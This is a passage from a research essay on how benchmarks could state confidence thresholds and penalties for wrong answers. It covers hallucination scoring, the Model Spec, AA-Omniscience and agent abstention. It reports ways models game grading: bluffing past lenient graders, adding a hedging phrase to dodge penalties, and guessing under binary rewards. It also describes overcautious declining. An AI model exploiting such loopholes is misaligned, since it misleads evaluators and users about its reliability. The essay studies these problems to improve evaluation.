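Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer in homework help and 100 points in medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 99%. Their penalty accounts for both the harm from an error and the time needed to check an answer, which ranges from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof.

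The order is sensible, but a question's subject is a poor guide to its threshold. The threshold for the legal citation rose from 17% to 99% only because of what the lawyer did next. A student who can look up the solution at the back of the book needs a lower threshold than one who will learn a wrong method and use it in an exam.

Diagnosis is a difficult example for another reason. The medical thresholds above are low because the more harmful mistake is failing to act. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses a range of 5% to 50% for opioid misuse screening. A 99% threshold makes sense when the more harmful mistake is to state something false, such as a wrong dose. A diagnostic assistant can make both kinds of mistake. If it puts the chance that a mole is cancerous at 30%, it shouldn't tell the patient that the mole is cancer, but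 it should tell them to have it examined. If a wrong answer carried a 100-point penalty and the only alternative to a diagnosis were "I don't know", the assistant would give no warning. Such a penalty is safe only if someone else reliably examines the patient when the assistant abstains.

A 100-point penalty is also hard to use in a test. If the answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred, a model that answers all hundred correctly scores 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than declining every question. Testers would also need about 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 1%.

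There is also little evidence that models can handle a penalty this large. Mohamadi and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 points in prompts to 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At 100 points per error, that is an average net loss of more than 9 points per question. The largest penalty the researchers used in training was 20 points, which was already enough to make a model decline every question.

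### Does the number have to match the harm?

Kalai and colleagues think real harms vary too much to specify, and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the prompt states them. One reason to agree is that such a test measures whether a model can follow a stated threshold, so the thresholds in the test don't have to match the ones people will use later. If a model follows thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% in a benchmark, a hospital could set its own at 95%.

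This works only if the ability carries over to thresholds outside the test. The ByteDance model described earlier kept adjusting up to 95%, beyond the range used in its training, but that test used contest math problems. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the penalty from 9 points to 99. Benchmarks that stop at 90% therefore provide little evidence about uses in which one error outweighs dozens of right answers.

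The formula also shows that arbitrary thresholds are fairly harmless for everyday questions but risky for the ones people worry about most. A wrong threshold changes the decision only on questions where q lies between it and the correct threshold, and the expected loss on each is (B + H) times the distance between q and the correct threshold. If the model uses 25% instead of 17% for the checked citation and withholds a suggestion with a 20% chance of being right, the lawyer loses one minute on average. If it uses 90% instead of 99% for the dose that can wait and gives an answer with a 95% chance of being right, the expected loss is four times the value of a right answer.

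That is an argument for having each field set its own thresholds, since doctors and lawyers know more than benchmark designers about the harm errors do in their work. But some errors within a field do much more harm than others. Suppose that on nine dosing questions out of ten, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, while on the tenth it does 500 times as much. If errors are equally likely on both kinds of question, the average harm is 50.9 times the benefit of a right answer, and the threshold for the field is 98%. But the right threshold is 50% for the first nine questions and 99.8% for the tenth. A single 98% threshold would make the model withhold many useful answers and still be too lenient on questions where a mistake could kill someone.

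People facing the same decision can disagree too. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds for treatment.

A field could instead agree on a plausible range for each type of decision, as the breast cancer study did for referrals. Benchmarks would then report scores across that range, and a hospital could look at the part that matched its use. This would help buyers choose a model, but it wouldn't produce the single ranking that leaderboards are meant to provide. It also wouldn't settle which number to put in the prompt when someone asks a real question.

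### Who should choose the threshold?

The user knows most of what the formula requires, including how urgently they need an answer and whether they will check it. But the harm from a wrong answer often falls on someone else, such as a doctor's patient or a lawyer's client. A user who considers only their own losses will choose too low a threshold.

The company that deploys the model in a product is better placed to consider those other people, especially if it can be held liable for errors. But it may be too cautious, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit, while withholding a useful answer usually goes unnoticed. The model's developer knows how reliable the model's confidence is on different subjects but knows the least about what a particular answer will be used for.

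OpenAI already has rules for dividing this kind of authority in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, companies that build applications give directions within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and application builders can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

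Thresholds would fit this arrangement fairly well. A company offering a medical assistant could set a minimum of, say, 95% for doses, and users could raise it but not lower it. But in the urgent dose case, the person would be better off with any answer above 39% confidence, and the assistant would withhold every answer below 95%. A company could allow exceptions for emergencies, but people who weren't in an emergency could claim those exceptions too.

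There is a good case for showing the user the threshold, whoever chooses it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that applies its own threshold without disclosing it does something similar, because a user who sees "I don't know" can't tell whether the model's confidence was near zero or 90%.

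It also seems better to state the threshold in the prompt than to have the model derive it from a description of the stakes. In the prompt experiments described earlier, models hardly reacted to larger penalties, and GPT-4o responded more when the prompt gave a percentage.

### What if nobody states a threshold?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question don't mention a threshold, so the model needs a default. An earlier version of the Model Spec, dated October 27 (OpenAI, 2025), ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a right answer hedged with words such as "I think", no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It also calls for more caution when an error could do serious harm.

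The section doesn't give a numerical threshold, and the ranking doesn't imply one. If a right answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, any penalty above 0 for a wrong answer fits the ranking, so the threshold could be 1% or 99%.

Allowing hedged answers adds a second threshold. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. The model should then decline when its chance of being right is below 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer confidently above that. Different values would move both cut-offs, even if the ranking of outcomes stayed the same.

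The Spec's examples suggest that the default should vary with the situation. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. Guessing that it is ibuprofen and flatly refusing to help both break the rules. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug. In another, the model faces a hard contest math problem. A flawed solution is only a minor fault if the model points out the assumption it is unsure of, but replying that the question is too hard is a violation. The guidance is sensible, but it requires the model to judge the stakes as well as its chance of being right, and testers can't check its decisions against a known threshold.

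Newsroom America reports that in the 2026 Spec, OpenAI still expects models to be truthful about their uncertainty. Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found that guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

A fixed default would be easier to test, and 50% is the obvious candidate. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of a test for the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA, used 50% as a neutral reference point because it weights false positives and false negatives equally. It also states that 50% is not a universal boundary for clinical decisions.

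Whether 50% is a good default for a chatbot depends on who uses it. In the earlier 100-question example, suppose some users don't mind errors at all and others need 90% confidence. With a default of 50%, the first group scores 6 points lower than it would with its ideal threshold, and the second group scores 90 points lower. With a default of 90%, the first group scores 24 points lower and the second loses nothing. If a right answer is worth the same to everyone, the 90% default is better overall when more than one user in six needs 90% confidence.

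The model can also ask the user how the answer will be used. Under the 2025 Spec, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For the legal citation, asking whether the lawyer will look up the case before filing it is enough to decide between a 17% threshold and a 99% one.

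## Which benchmarks penalize wrong answers, and do any announce the penalty?

Few well-known benchmarks penalize wrong answers, and no leading one appears to announce the penalty. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, comes closest to doing both. It deducts a point for each wrong answer, but its published prompt doesn't mention the deduction.

A benchmark can partly adopt the 2025 proposal by publishing the share of wrong answers next to the share of right ones without changing its main score, or by subtracting errors from the score. The full proposal also requires the prompt to state the penalty or the confidence threshold.

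### The ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey

Kalai and colleagues took their ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Two of the leaderboards combine tests made by others: the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a large evaluation framework, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two are the leaderboards for SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Leaderboard |
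| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions, ten options each | Multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | Automatic checks | HELM, Open LLM |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad math | Language model compares with answer key | HELM |
| WildBench | Real user chats | Language model gives 1 to 10 points | HELM |
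| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | Open LLM |
| MATH, level 5 | Contest math | Language model compares with answer key | Open LLM |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | Open LLM |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Patch must pass tests | Own |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 very hard academic questions | Multiple choice, or language model compares with answer key | Own |

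Of the ten benchmarks, only WildBench gives any credit for "I don't know". Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, which probably describes an abstention, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations. WildBench may therefore encourage guessing more than the other nine, where a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention.

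Grading by language models can also reward bluffing, because these graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in math. This would also affect tests with penalties. Suppose the stated threshold is 75% and the grader accepts one wrong answer in five. An answer with a chance q of being right then earns the point with probability q + 0.2(1 − q). This is above 75% whenever q is above about 69%, so a model would maximize its expected score by answering from about 69% instead of the stated 75%.

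Developers used the same tests to present their models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI had published results on all three.

### Replaced more often than changed

The survey describes mid-2025, and test makers may have changed their rules since. Several of the ten benchmarks it covers have also lost influence. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Artificial Analysis combines a set of tests into an overall ranking called the Intelligence Index, which in November 2025 included MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest part of GPQA. By June 2026, MMLU-Pro was gone and GPQA had a weight of 6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version, 5.0.1, includes only one of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, in a revised form called HLE-Diamond.

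Most of the tests that replaced older ones still don't penalize wrong answers. Seven of the nine tests in the current index, which together carry 70% of the weight, give 0 for a failed attempt and would also give 0 for no attempt. Replacing the old tests would have been a convenient time to introduce penalties, since people don't expect scores on a new test to match those on an old one.

HLE-Diamond is one of those seven. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the original exam, cut it to 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The official prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. The original exam used these scores to calculate calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in 2025. Artificial Analysis follows the official scripts but counts only right answers in its index.

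A model with low calibration error can still hallucinate often, as described earlier. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also have high calibration error without hallucinating. If it is always right but always reports 0% confidence, its calibration error is the worst possible.

Testers could apply a threshold to the model's confidence scores after it has answered, as Wang and colleagues did with Humanity's Last Exam. They could then calculate a benchmark score at any threshold without running the model again. This would test the model's reported confidence instead of its own decision to answer or abstain, but it would require no new questions or prompt.

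### Reporting errors without subtracting them

Several factuality tests count wrong answers and abstentions separately. SimpleQA is one, and OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports accuracy on it alongside the hallucination rate. HalluHard reports the hallucination rate as its main result. A careful reader can tell from these figures when one model guesses more than another.

However, they don't set a penalty for errors, so readers have to decide how many right answers are worth one wrong one. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified use an F-score that takes into account both right answers and declining to answer when unsure, but the confidence threshold it implies is only half the model's current score, as explained earlier, so it is never above 50% and is far lower for a weak model.

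*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's AI benchmark, is about what the British fact-checking charity calls chatbots' "confidence problem".

### How AA-Omniscience scores a wrong answer

*AA-Omniscience* takes up the suggestion of a fixed penalty that Wei and colleagues had made for SimpleQA. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. Models answer from memory, without web access. If c answers are right, p partly right and i wrong, and the model abstains a times, its score is

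100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns 0. The overall score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. Artificial Analysis first called this score the Omniscience Index and now calls it the net score.

A 1-point penalty normally implies a confidence threshold of 50%, but here partly right answers earn 0, like abstentions. For example, the paper includes a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8 and "25" counts as partly right. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if its chance of being fully right is below 50%. With a 40% chance of being right, 25% of being partly right and 35% of being wrong, it gains an average of 0.05 points. This scoring doesn't penalize an honest but less precise answer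 that counts as partly right, whereas binary grading could.

The published prompt names the topic and asks for the answer without an explanation. It instructs the model to make clear when it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt doesn't give any point values or a confidence threshold.

That sentence ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, but it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before answering. A model could follow it by answering only when 90% sure or by answering when 20% sure, while the scoring assumes a threshold of about 50%. If a model abstains too often, the score can't show whether it misjudged its knowledge or took the prompt to be stricter than the scoring. The test therefore measures how cautious a model is after a general warning, but not whether it would adjust to a different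 threshold.

### How to read the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

i/(p + i + a).

VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate applies only to the 46% of questions that the model failed to get right, so it gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, not 88%. Its net score of 13 was still the highest at the time.

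The rate measures how often a model guesses when it should have declined, not how often a user will see a wrong answer. A model that gets 99 out of 100 questions right and the last one wrong, rather than partly right, has a rate of 100%. A model's rate can also rise when it learns more. Suppose it gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 40%. If it then learns the answers to all 30, it still gets 20 wrong, but its rate is now 100%.

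The next table shows four models from the first results in November 2025. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, except for the net score for Claude 4.1 Opus. The fourth column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
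| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 46% | 31% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 50% | 39% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 56% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 58% | 22% | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four, and GPT-5 the highest. But when Haiku did answer, it was wrong slightly more often than GPT-5. It declined far more questions and answered far fewer correctly. The paper suggests that such models may suit systems with search tools, where they can look up an answer instead of declining.

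Larger models were generally more accurate, but not consistently better at declining to answer. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Is a 1-point penalty too harsh?

Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The paper calls this a limitation and suggests that a later version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answers everything and gets half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

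A half-point penalty implies a threshold of about 33%. Under it, all four models in the table would have scored above zero, with Haiku at about 5 and Claude 4.1 Opus at about 21. But a silent model's fourth place isn't necessarily a flaw. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, most of those models did more harm than good on these questions, and users would have been better off with no answers. A lower penalty is justified only if errors do less harm, for example because users check the answers.

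In practice, no model came close to declining everything. The most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

Artificial Analysis kept the 1-point penalty when it revised the test in October 2026. It dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added others, for a new total of 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

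### Results on the revised test

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, the best score was 4.8, on easier questions. The gain comes partly from more correct answers and partly from more declined questions.

The published figures are enough to work out roughly how two of the leaders divide their answers. The first row doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.

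| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly and would lead Gemini 4 Carbon by nine points under binary grading. Gemini leads once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%. At a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, Gemini would score about 18 and Claude about −130.

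That last comparison is unfair to Claude Fable 5.1 because its prompt didn't mention that errors would lose 9 points. It might have declined many more questions if the prompt had stated a 90% threshold. That possibility is the argument for announcing the threshold, but AA-Omniscience can't test it because it scores every model at one unstated threshold.

Outside researchers could test which models adjust to stated confidence thresholds by running Artificial Analysis's new sample of public questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% in the prompt. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991.

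### What restraint is worth in the overall index

Buyers and reporters are more likely to look at the Intelligence Index than at one of its nine parts. Artificial Analysis includes accuracy and the hallucination rate in the index separately, rather than the net score, and has changed their weights several times.

| Version of the index | Accuracy | Low hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
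| 4.1, June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 5.0.1, current | 10% | 5% |

Accuracy and restraint started with equal weight, but accuracy now has twice as much. Restraint's 5% can still matter when the leading models are close together. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 4.5 points for its low hallucination rate, compared with about 1.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. In June 2026, one point separated the top two models then available.

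Splitting the score in this way produces a strange incentive. Let c be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. If the model answers one more question that it would have declined, with a chance q of being right, its expected contribution to the index changes in proportion to

10q − 5 × (1 − q + hq)/(1 − c).

The first term is the gain in accuracy, and the second is the change in the hallucination rate. The hq appears because a right answer removes one question from the group the model failed to get right, so its existing errors make up a larger share of that group. Setting the expression to zero gives the chance of being right at which answering breaks even:

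q = 1/(2(1 − c) + 1 − h).

The break-even confidence for answering is 33% for a model that declines everything and 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Claude Fable 5.1, it is slightly above 100%, so answering another question would lower its total even if the answer were certain to be right. Per hundred questions, its 68 right and 22 wrong answers earn 6.80 points for accuracy and 1.56 for restraint, or 8.36 in total. With 69 right and still 22 wrong, it would earn 6.90 and 1.45, or 8.35.

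The loss is tiny and depends on rounded figures. It seems unlikely that any developer would make a model hide what it knows for a hundredth of a point. But no prompt could state a correct threshold for this part of the index, because every model has a different one. The net score doesn't have this problem. A benchmark can announce its threshold only if its score adds up question by question, as it does in the 2025 proposal.

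### When one error cancels all the credit

Some newer tests withhold credit from work that contains an error. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs outside its main index, gives AI agents 120 legal tasks. A task scores 0 if the finished work contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement.

Unfinished work also scores 0. Suppose a memo has to state a filing deadline and the model isn't sure of the date. It should guess, because leaving the date out scores 0 just as a wrong date does, and only a correct guess can avoid that. The rule does discourage unnecessary claims, such as an extra citation, because these can only lose credit.

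AutomationBench-AA, which has a 5% weight in the main index, does create a confidence threshold. Agents carry out office tasks in simulated business software. They earn credit for each objective they complete but score 0 if they break something they were supposed to leave alone. If an agent has completed 60% of the objectives, and one more action will either complete another 10% or break something, then stopping scores 60 and succeeding scores 70. Acting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60/70, or about 86%. An agent that hasn't completed any objectives has no score to lose, so it should act even if success is unlikely.

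Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam is strict about errors in another way. It measures how often models get easy questions right every single time, and the leading model scores 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). This tests consistency on questions a model can answer, which is a different skill from declining the ones it can't.

### Has any leaderboard announced the penalty?

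None of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey deducted points for errors. In the current Intelligence Index, AA-Omniscience is the only test that scores a wrong answer below an abstention. Its original prompt gives no number for the penalty, and the changes Artificial Analysis lists for the 2026 revision are to the questions, not the prompt.

Artificial Analysis also has a separate Decision Index, for which it adapted the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and added an option to decline. A stated threshold would fit naturally there, though a test can offer the option to decline without stating the penalty for a wrong answer. Otherwise, prompts with explicit thresholds or penalties come from research papers, such as the experiments described earlier.

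Some prompts instead discourage models from giving up. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects with a 15% weight in the index, agents can abandon a task that they have concluded is impossible, but the instructions say of this option, "Do not use it to escape difficulty." That is reasonable advice for an office assistant that might otherwise give up too easily, but usual instructions like this one are far from a confidence threshold.

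### Why test makers stop short

Artificial Analysis has explained why it penalizes errors on factual questions but not on other tasks. When it announced *AA-Omniscience*, the firm said that every major evaluation dataset encourages guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues had argued two months earlier. It held that "factual information should never be made up", but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. Failed code is also easier to notice than a made-up date, because the failure often shows when someone runs the code.

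The firm's view conflicts with the 2025 proposal, which named SWE-bench as an example of a mainstream test that should adopt thresholds. If most test makers share the firm's view, penalties will remain limited to tests of factual knowledge, and other tests will keep using binary scores.

The reason other test makers haven't followed is less clear. Kalai and colleagues note that few researchers have studied what holds back hallucination benchmarks, and quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that such tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community."

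There are some obvious obstacles to adding stated confidence thresholds to a benchmark. A new scoring rule makes old results hard to compare with new ones. Running a test at three thresholds takes about three times as much computing and produces three scores, while a leaderboard has room for only one. Test makers would also have to defend their choice of thresholds to developers whose models drop in the rankings.

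None of these obstacles explains why a test that already deducts points doesn't mention it in the prompt. AA-Omniscience could state its 1-point penalty and 50% threshold in one sentence without changing its questions, grading or cost. The scores might no longer be comparable with earlier ones, but Artificial Analysis had already accepted that when it replaced the questions in October. None of this shows whether stating the penalty would change how developers train their models.

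## Can a threshold apply to long answers, web search and coding tasks?

The 2025 rule is designed for a single question that a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer. To apply a threshold to a long text or a software patch, testers first have to decide what counts as a single answer and what counts as declining to give one.

Kalai and colleagues note that open-ended writing fits their framework if a response with even one falsehood counts as an error. Suppose a model can write a biography with thirty claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole biography is free of errors is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the model should refuse to write it at any threshold above that. To meet a threshold of 75%, it would have to be about 99% sure of every claim.

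Yet on average, 28.5 of the biography's 30 claims would be right. At a 75% threshold, where each error loses 3 points, the biography would earn an average of 28.5 − 1.5 × 3 = 24 points if each claim were scored separately, but lose about 2.1 points if it were scored as one answer. Errors often occur together, so the chance of a flawless text is higher than 21%, but a single threshold for the whole text would still lead the model to withhold many useful answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination, depending on the number of errors.

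### Marking doubtful steps

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to attach a confidence to each step of a math solution. An interface can then highlight every step whose confidence is below the user's threshold. They chose highlighting because the steps depend on each other, so replacing one with "I don't know" would often make the solution incoherent.

The training data didn't show which steps were right, so the model had to learn from the final answer alone. Wu and colleagues combined the step confidences into one number for the whole solution, then applied the averaged reward described earlier. One version multiplies the confidences. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, so the model receives almost no penalty for a wrong final answer, even if 80% was far too high for most of the steps. The other version uses the lowest confidence. To report 11% for the solution, the model must then give at least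 one step a confidence of 11%, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of hard math problems. GPT-5 judged whether each step was right. The last two columns are calculated from the others using natural logarithms.

| Model | Steps right | SNR gain | Right steps per wrong one, all steps | Right steps per wrong one, unmarked steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
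| Qwen3-4B, product | 49.7% | 0.183 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-4B, minimum | 53.7% | 0.301 | 1.16 | 1.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.019 | 8.2 | 8.3 |

SNR gain, described earlier, is applied here to unmarked steps instead of answered questions. A gain of 0.183 means that the ratio of right to wrong steps is about 20% higher among unmarked steps than among all steps, and a gain of 0.019 means it is about 2% higher. Marking therefore helps the small model more, but Gemini's unmarked steps still contain far fewer errors. Gemini's confidence ranked right steps above wrong ones almost as well as the product version did, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.74. Gemini apparently reported low confidence so rarely that most thresholds marked very few steps.

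The critic network had the lowest calibration error for whole answers but didn't work for individual steps. Its estimate fell when a solution reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that caused it.

### A threshold for each claim

A biography has no final answer to train a model on, so researchers working on long factual texts check the claims against search results instead. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to list its claims with a confidence for each. In the last stage of training, a right claim earned 0.4 points, a wrong one lost 0.6 and an omitted one earned nothing. Including a claim therefore raises the expected score only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be right. This is the 2025 rule at a threshold of 60%, with the points multiplied by 0.4.

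The share of correct claims in the model's biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. Users can also set their own threshold, and a program removes claims below it before the model writes the final text. On biographies, though, the trained model's confidence separated correct claims from wrong ones no better than the original model's word probabilities (AUROC 0.676 versus 0.691), so a high threshold would probably remove many correct claims along with the wrong ones.

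Scoring each claim lets a model gain points by adding true statements that have little to do with the question, so Liu and Wang required claims to be relevant as well as correct.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared declining a whole answer with leaving out its unreliable parts. On biographies, Qwen3-8B scored 39.9 before training, 21.9 after it was trained to abstain, and 49.7 after it was trained to keep only the content it had labeled reliable. The comparison favors partial answers because a refusal scores 0 no matter how little the model knows.

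VeriScore also rewards guessing. It combines the share of a text's claims that are right with the number that are right, counted up to an expected number K. If S of the text's A claims are right and S is below K, the score is 2S/(A + K). This has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so adding a claim again raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For a biography that scores 40%, a claim with a 21% chance of being right would raise the expected score.

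### Scoring hedges, vaguer claims and questions

A model that is unsure of a detail can state it less precisely. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a method that makes each doubtful claim vaguer until the model's confidence in it passes a threshold. Kalai and colleagues' example of a birthday "sometime in autumn" is this kind of answer.

It is hard to decide how much credit to give a correct but vaguer answer, such as a season instead of a date. Suppose the threshold is 75%, with 1 point for a correct date and a 3-point penalty for any wrong answer, and a model is 90% sure of the date and 95% sure of the season. Giving the date earns 0.6 points on average. If a correct season also earns 1 point, giving the season earns 0.8 on average, so the model should withhold the date even though it is 90% sure of it. If a correct season earns only 0.3 points, giving it earns about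 0.14 on average, so the model should give the date. A model only 60% sure of the date but still 95% sure of the season would lose 0.6 points on average by giving the date, so it should give the season. The prompt would therefore have to state the credit for vaguer answers along with the threshold.

Hedging can let a model avoid penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a grader accepts "probably 3 July, but I'm not sure" as correct when the date is right and treats it as an abstention when the date is wrong. If the date has probability q of being right, the answer scores q on average and can never lose points, as under binary grading. A model could add the same phrase to all its answers. Graders can prevent this by ignoring the hedge and scoring the date, or by setting separate scores for right and wrong hedged answers.

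A clarifying question is harder to score, because its value depends on whether the model needed to ask. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their framework doesn't cover such misunderstandings.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is clear and feasible, and the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that makes it wrong to act. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the feasible task and refuses or asks on the changed one, so an agent that always asks scores 0. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

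The researchers don't count hedging as abstention if the agent goes ahead with the task anyway. For tasks that change something, such as deleting a file, a program checks the log for the action, and a language model judges the agent's final message. The log check can catch a deletion even if a lenient judge accepts the final message as a refusal. A biography has no such log, so its grader has to rely on the text and any evidence it can find.

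### Why search doesn't remove the reward for guessing

Binary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured the effect on agents that could search Wikipedia up to four times per question. They removed the passages that gave the answer, so the agent should have abstained. Qwen2.5-7B initially abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of training on right-or-wrong rewards, that fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

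*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that search agents trained with reinforcement learning were less likely than untrained ones to answer before they had enough evidence. However, training can teach an agent to collect more evidence without giving it a reason to stop guessing when the evidence doesn't exist.

Search can also mislead a model. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrases of a false claim to the collection that agents searched and left the correct source in place. The agents then switched to the false answer on 58% to 73% of the questions they had previously got right. The paraphrases filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching. If an agent treats eight paraphrases as eight independent sources, its confidence may pass even a high threshold.

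The researchers then trained an agent with a penalty of 0.1 points for a wrong answer. Abstaining earned a full point if the evidence was missing and nothing otherwise, which implies a threshold of only 9% once the agent has found the right source. Like the ByteDance team, they had to remove the division by the standard deviation. When they kept it, the agent soon declined 61% to 79% of the questions it could have answered, despite the small penalty.

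The finished agent was much better at getting past the false copies, but only a little better at declining the right questions. It declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was present. Search-R1, an agent trained on right-or-wrong rewards, declined only 0.2% of the questions with missing evidence when given its usual prompt. When its prompt allowed abstention, it declined 36.6% of those questions and 30.2% of the questions with evidence present. An agent from *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains specifically for abstention, declined none of the questions with missing evidence when given its own prompt.

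### What would abstaining mean for a software patch?

Kalai and colleagues proposed adding stated confidence thresholds to SWE-bench, but they didn't explain how a model would abstain from fixing a bug. One option is to tell the agent to submit a patch only if it is more than 75% sure the patch will pass the tests, and otherwise to submit nothing and report what it found. A passing patch would earn 1 point, a failing one would lose 3, and no patch would earn 0.

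Agents may not know their chances of success well enough to apply a threshold. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The same models then reviewed proposed patches and estimated the chance that each was right. The last column shows the average score under the 75% rule if the agent submits every patch.

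| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUROC | Score per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | −1.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | −2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | −1.92 |

The AUROCs are close to 0.5, so rejecting the patches with the lowest estimates would remove good ones almost as often as bad ones. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised Claude's AUROC to 0.64 but didn't help GPT-5.2 Codex. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge their work better.

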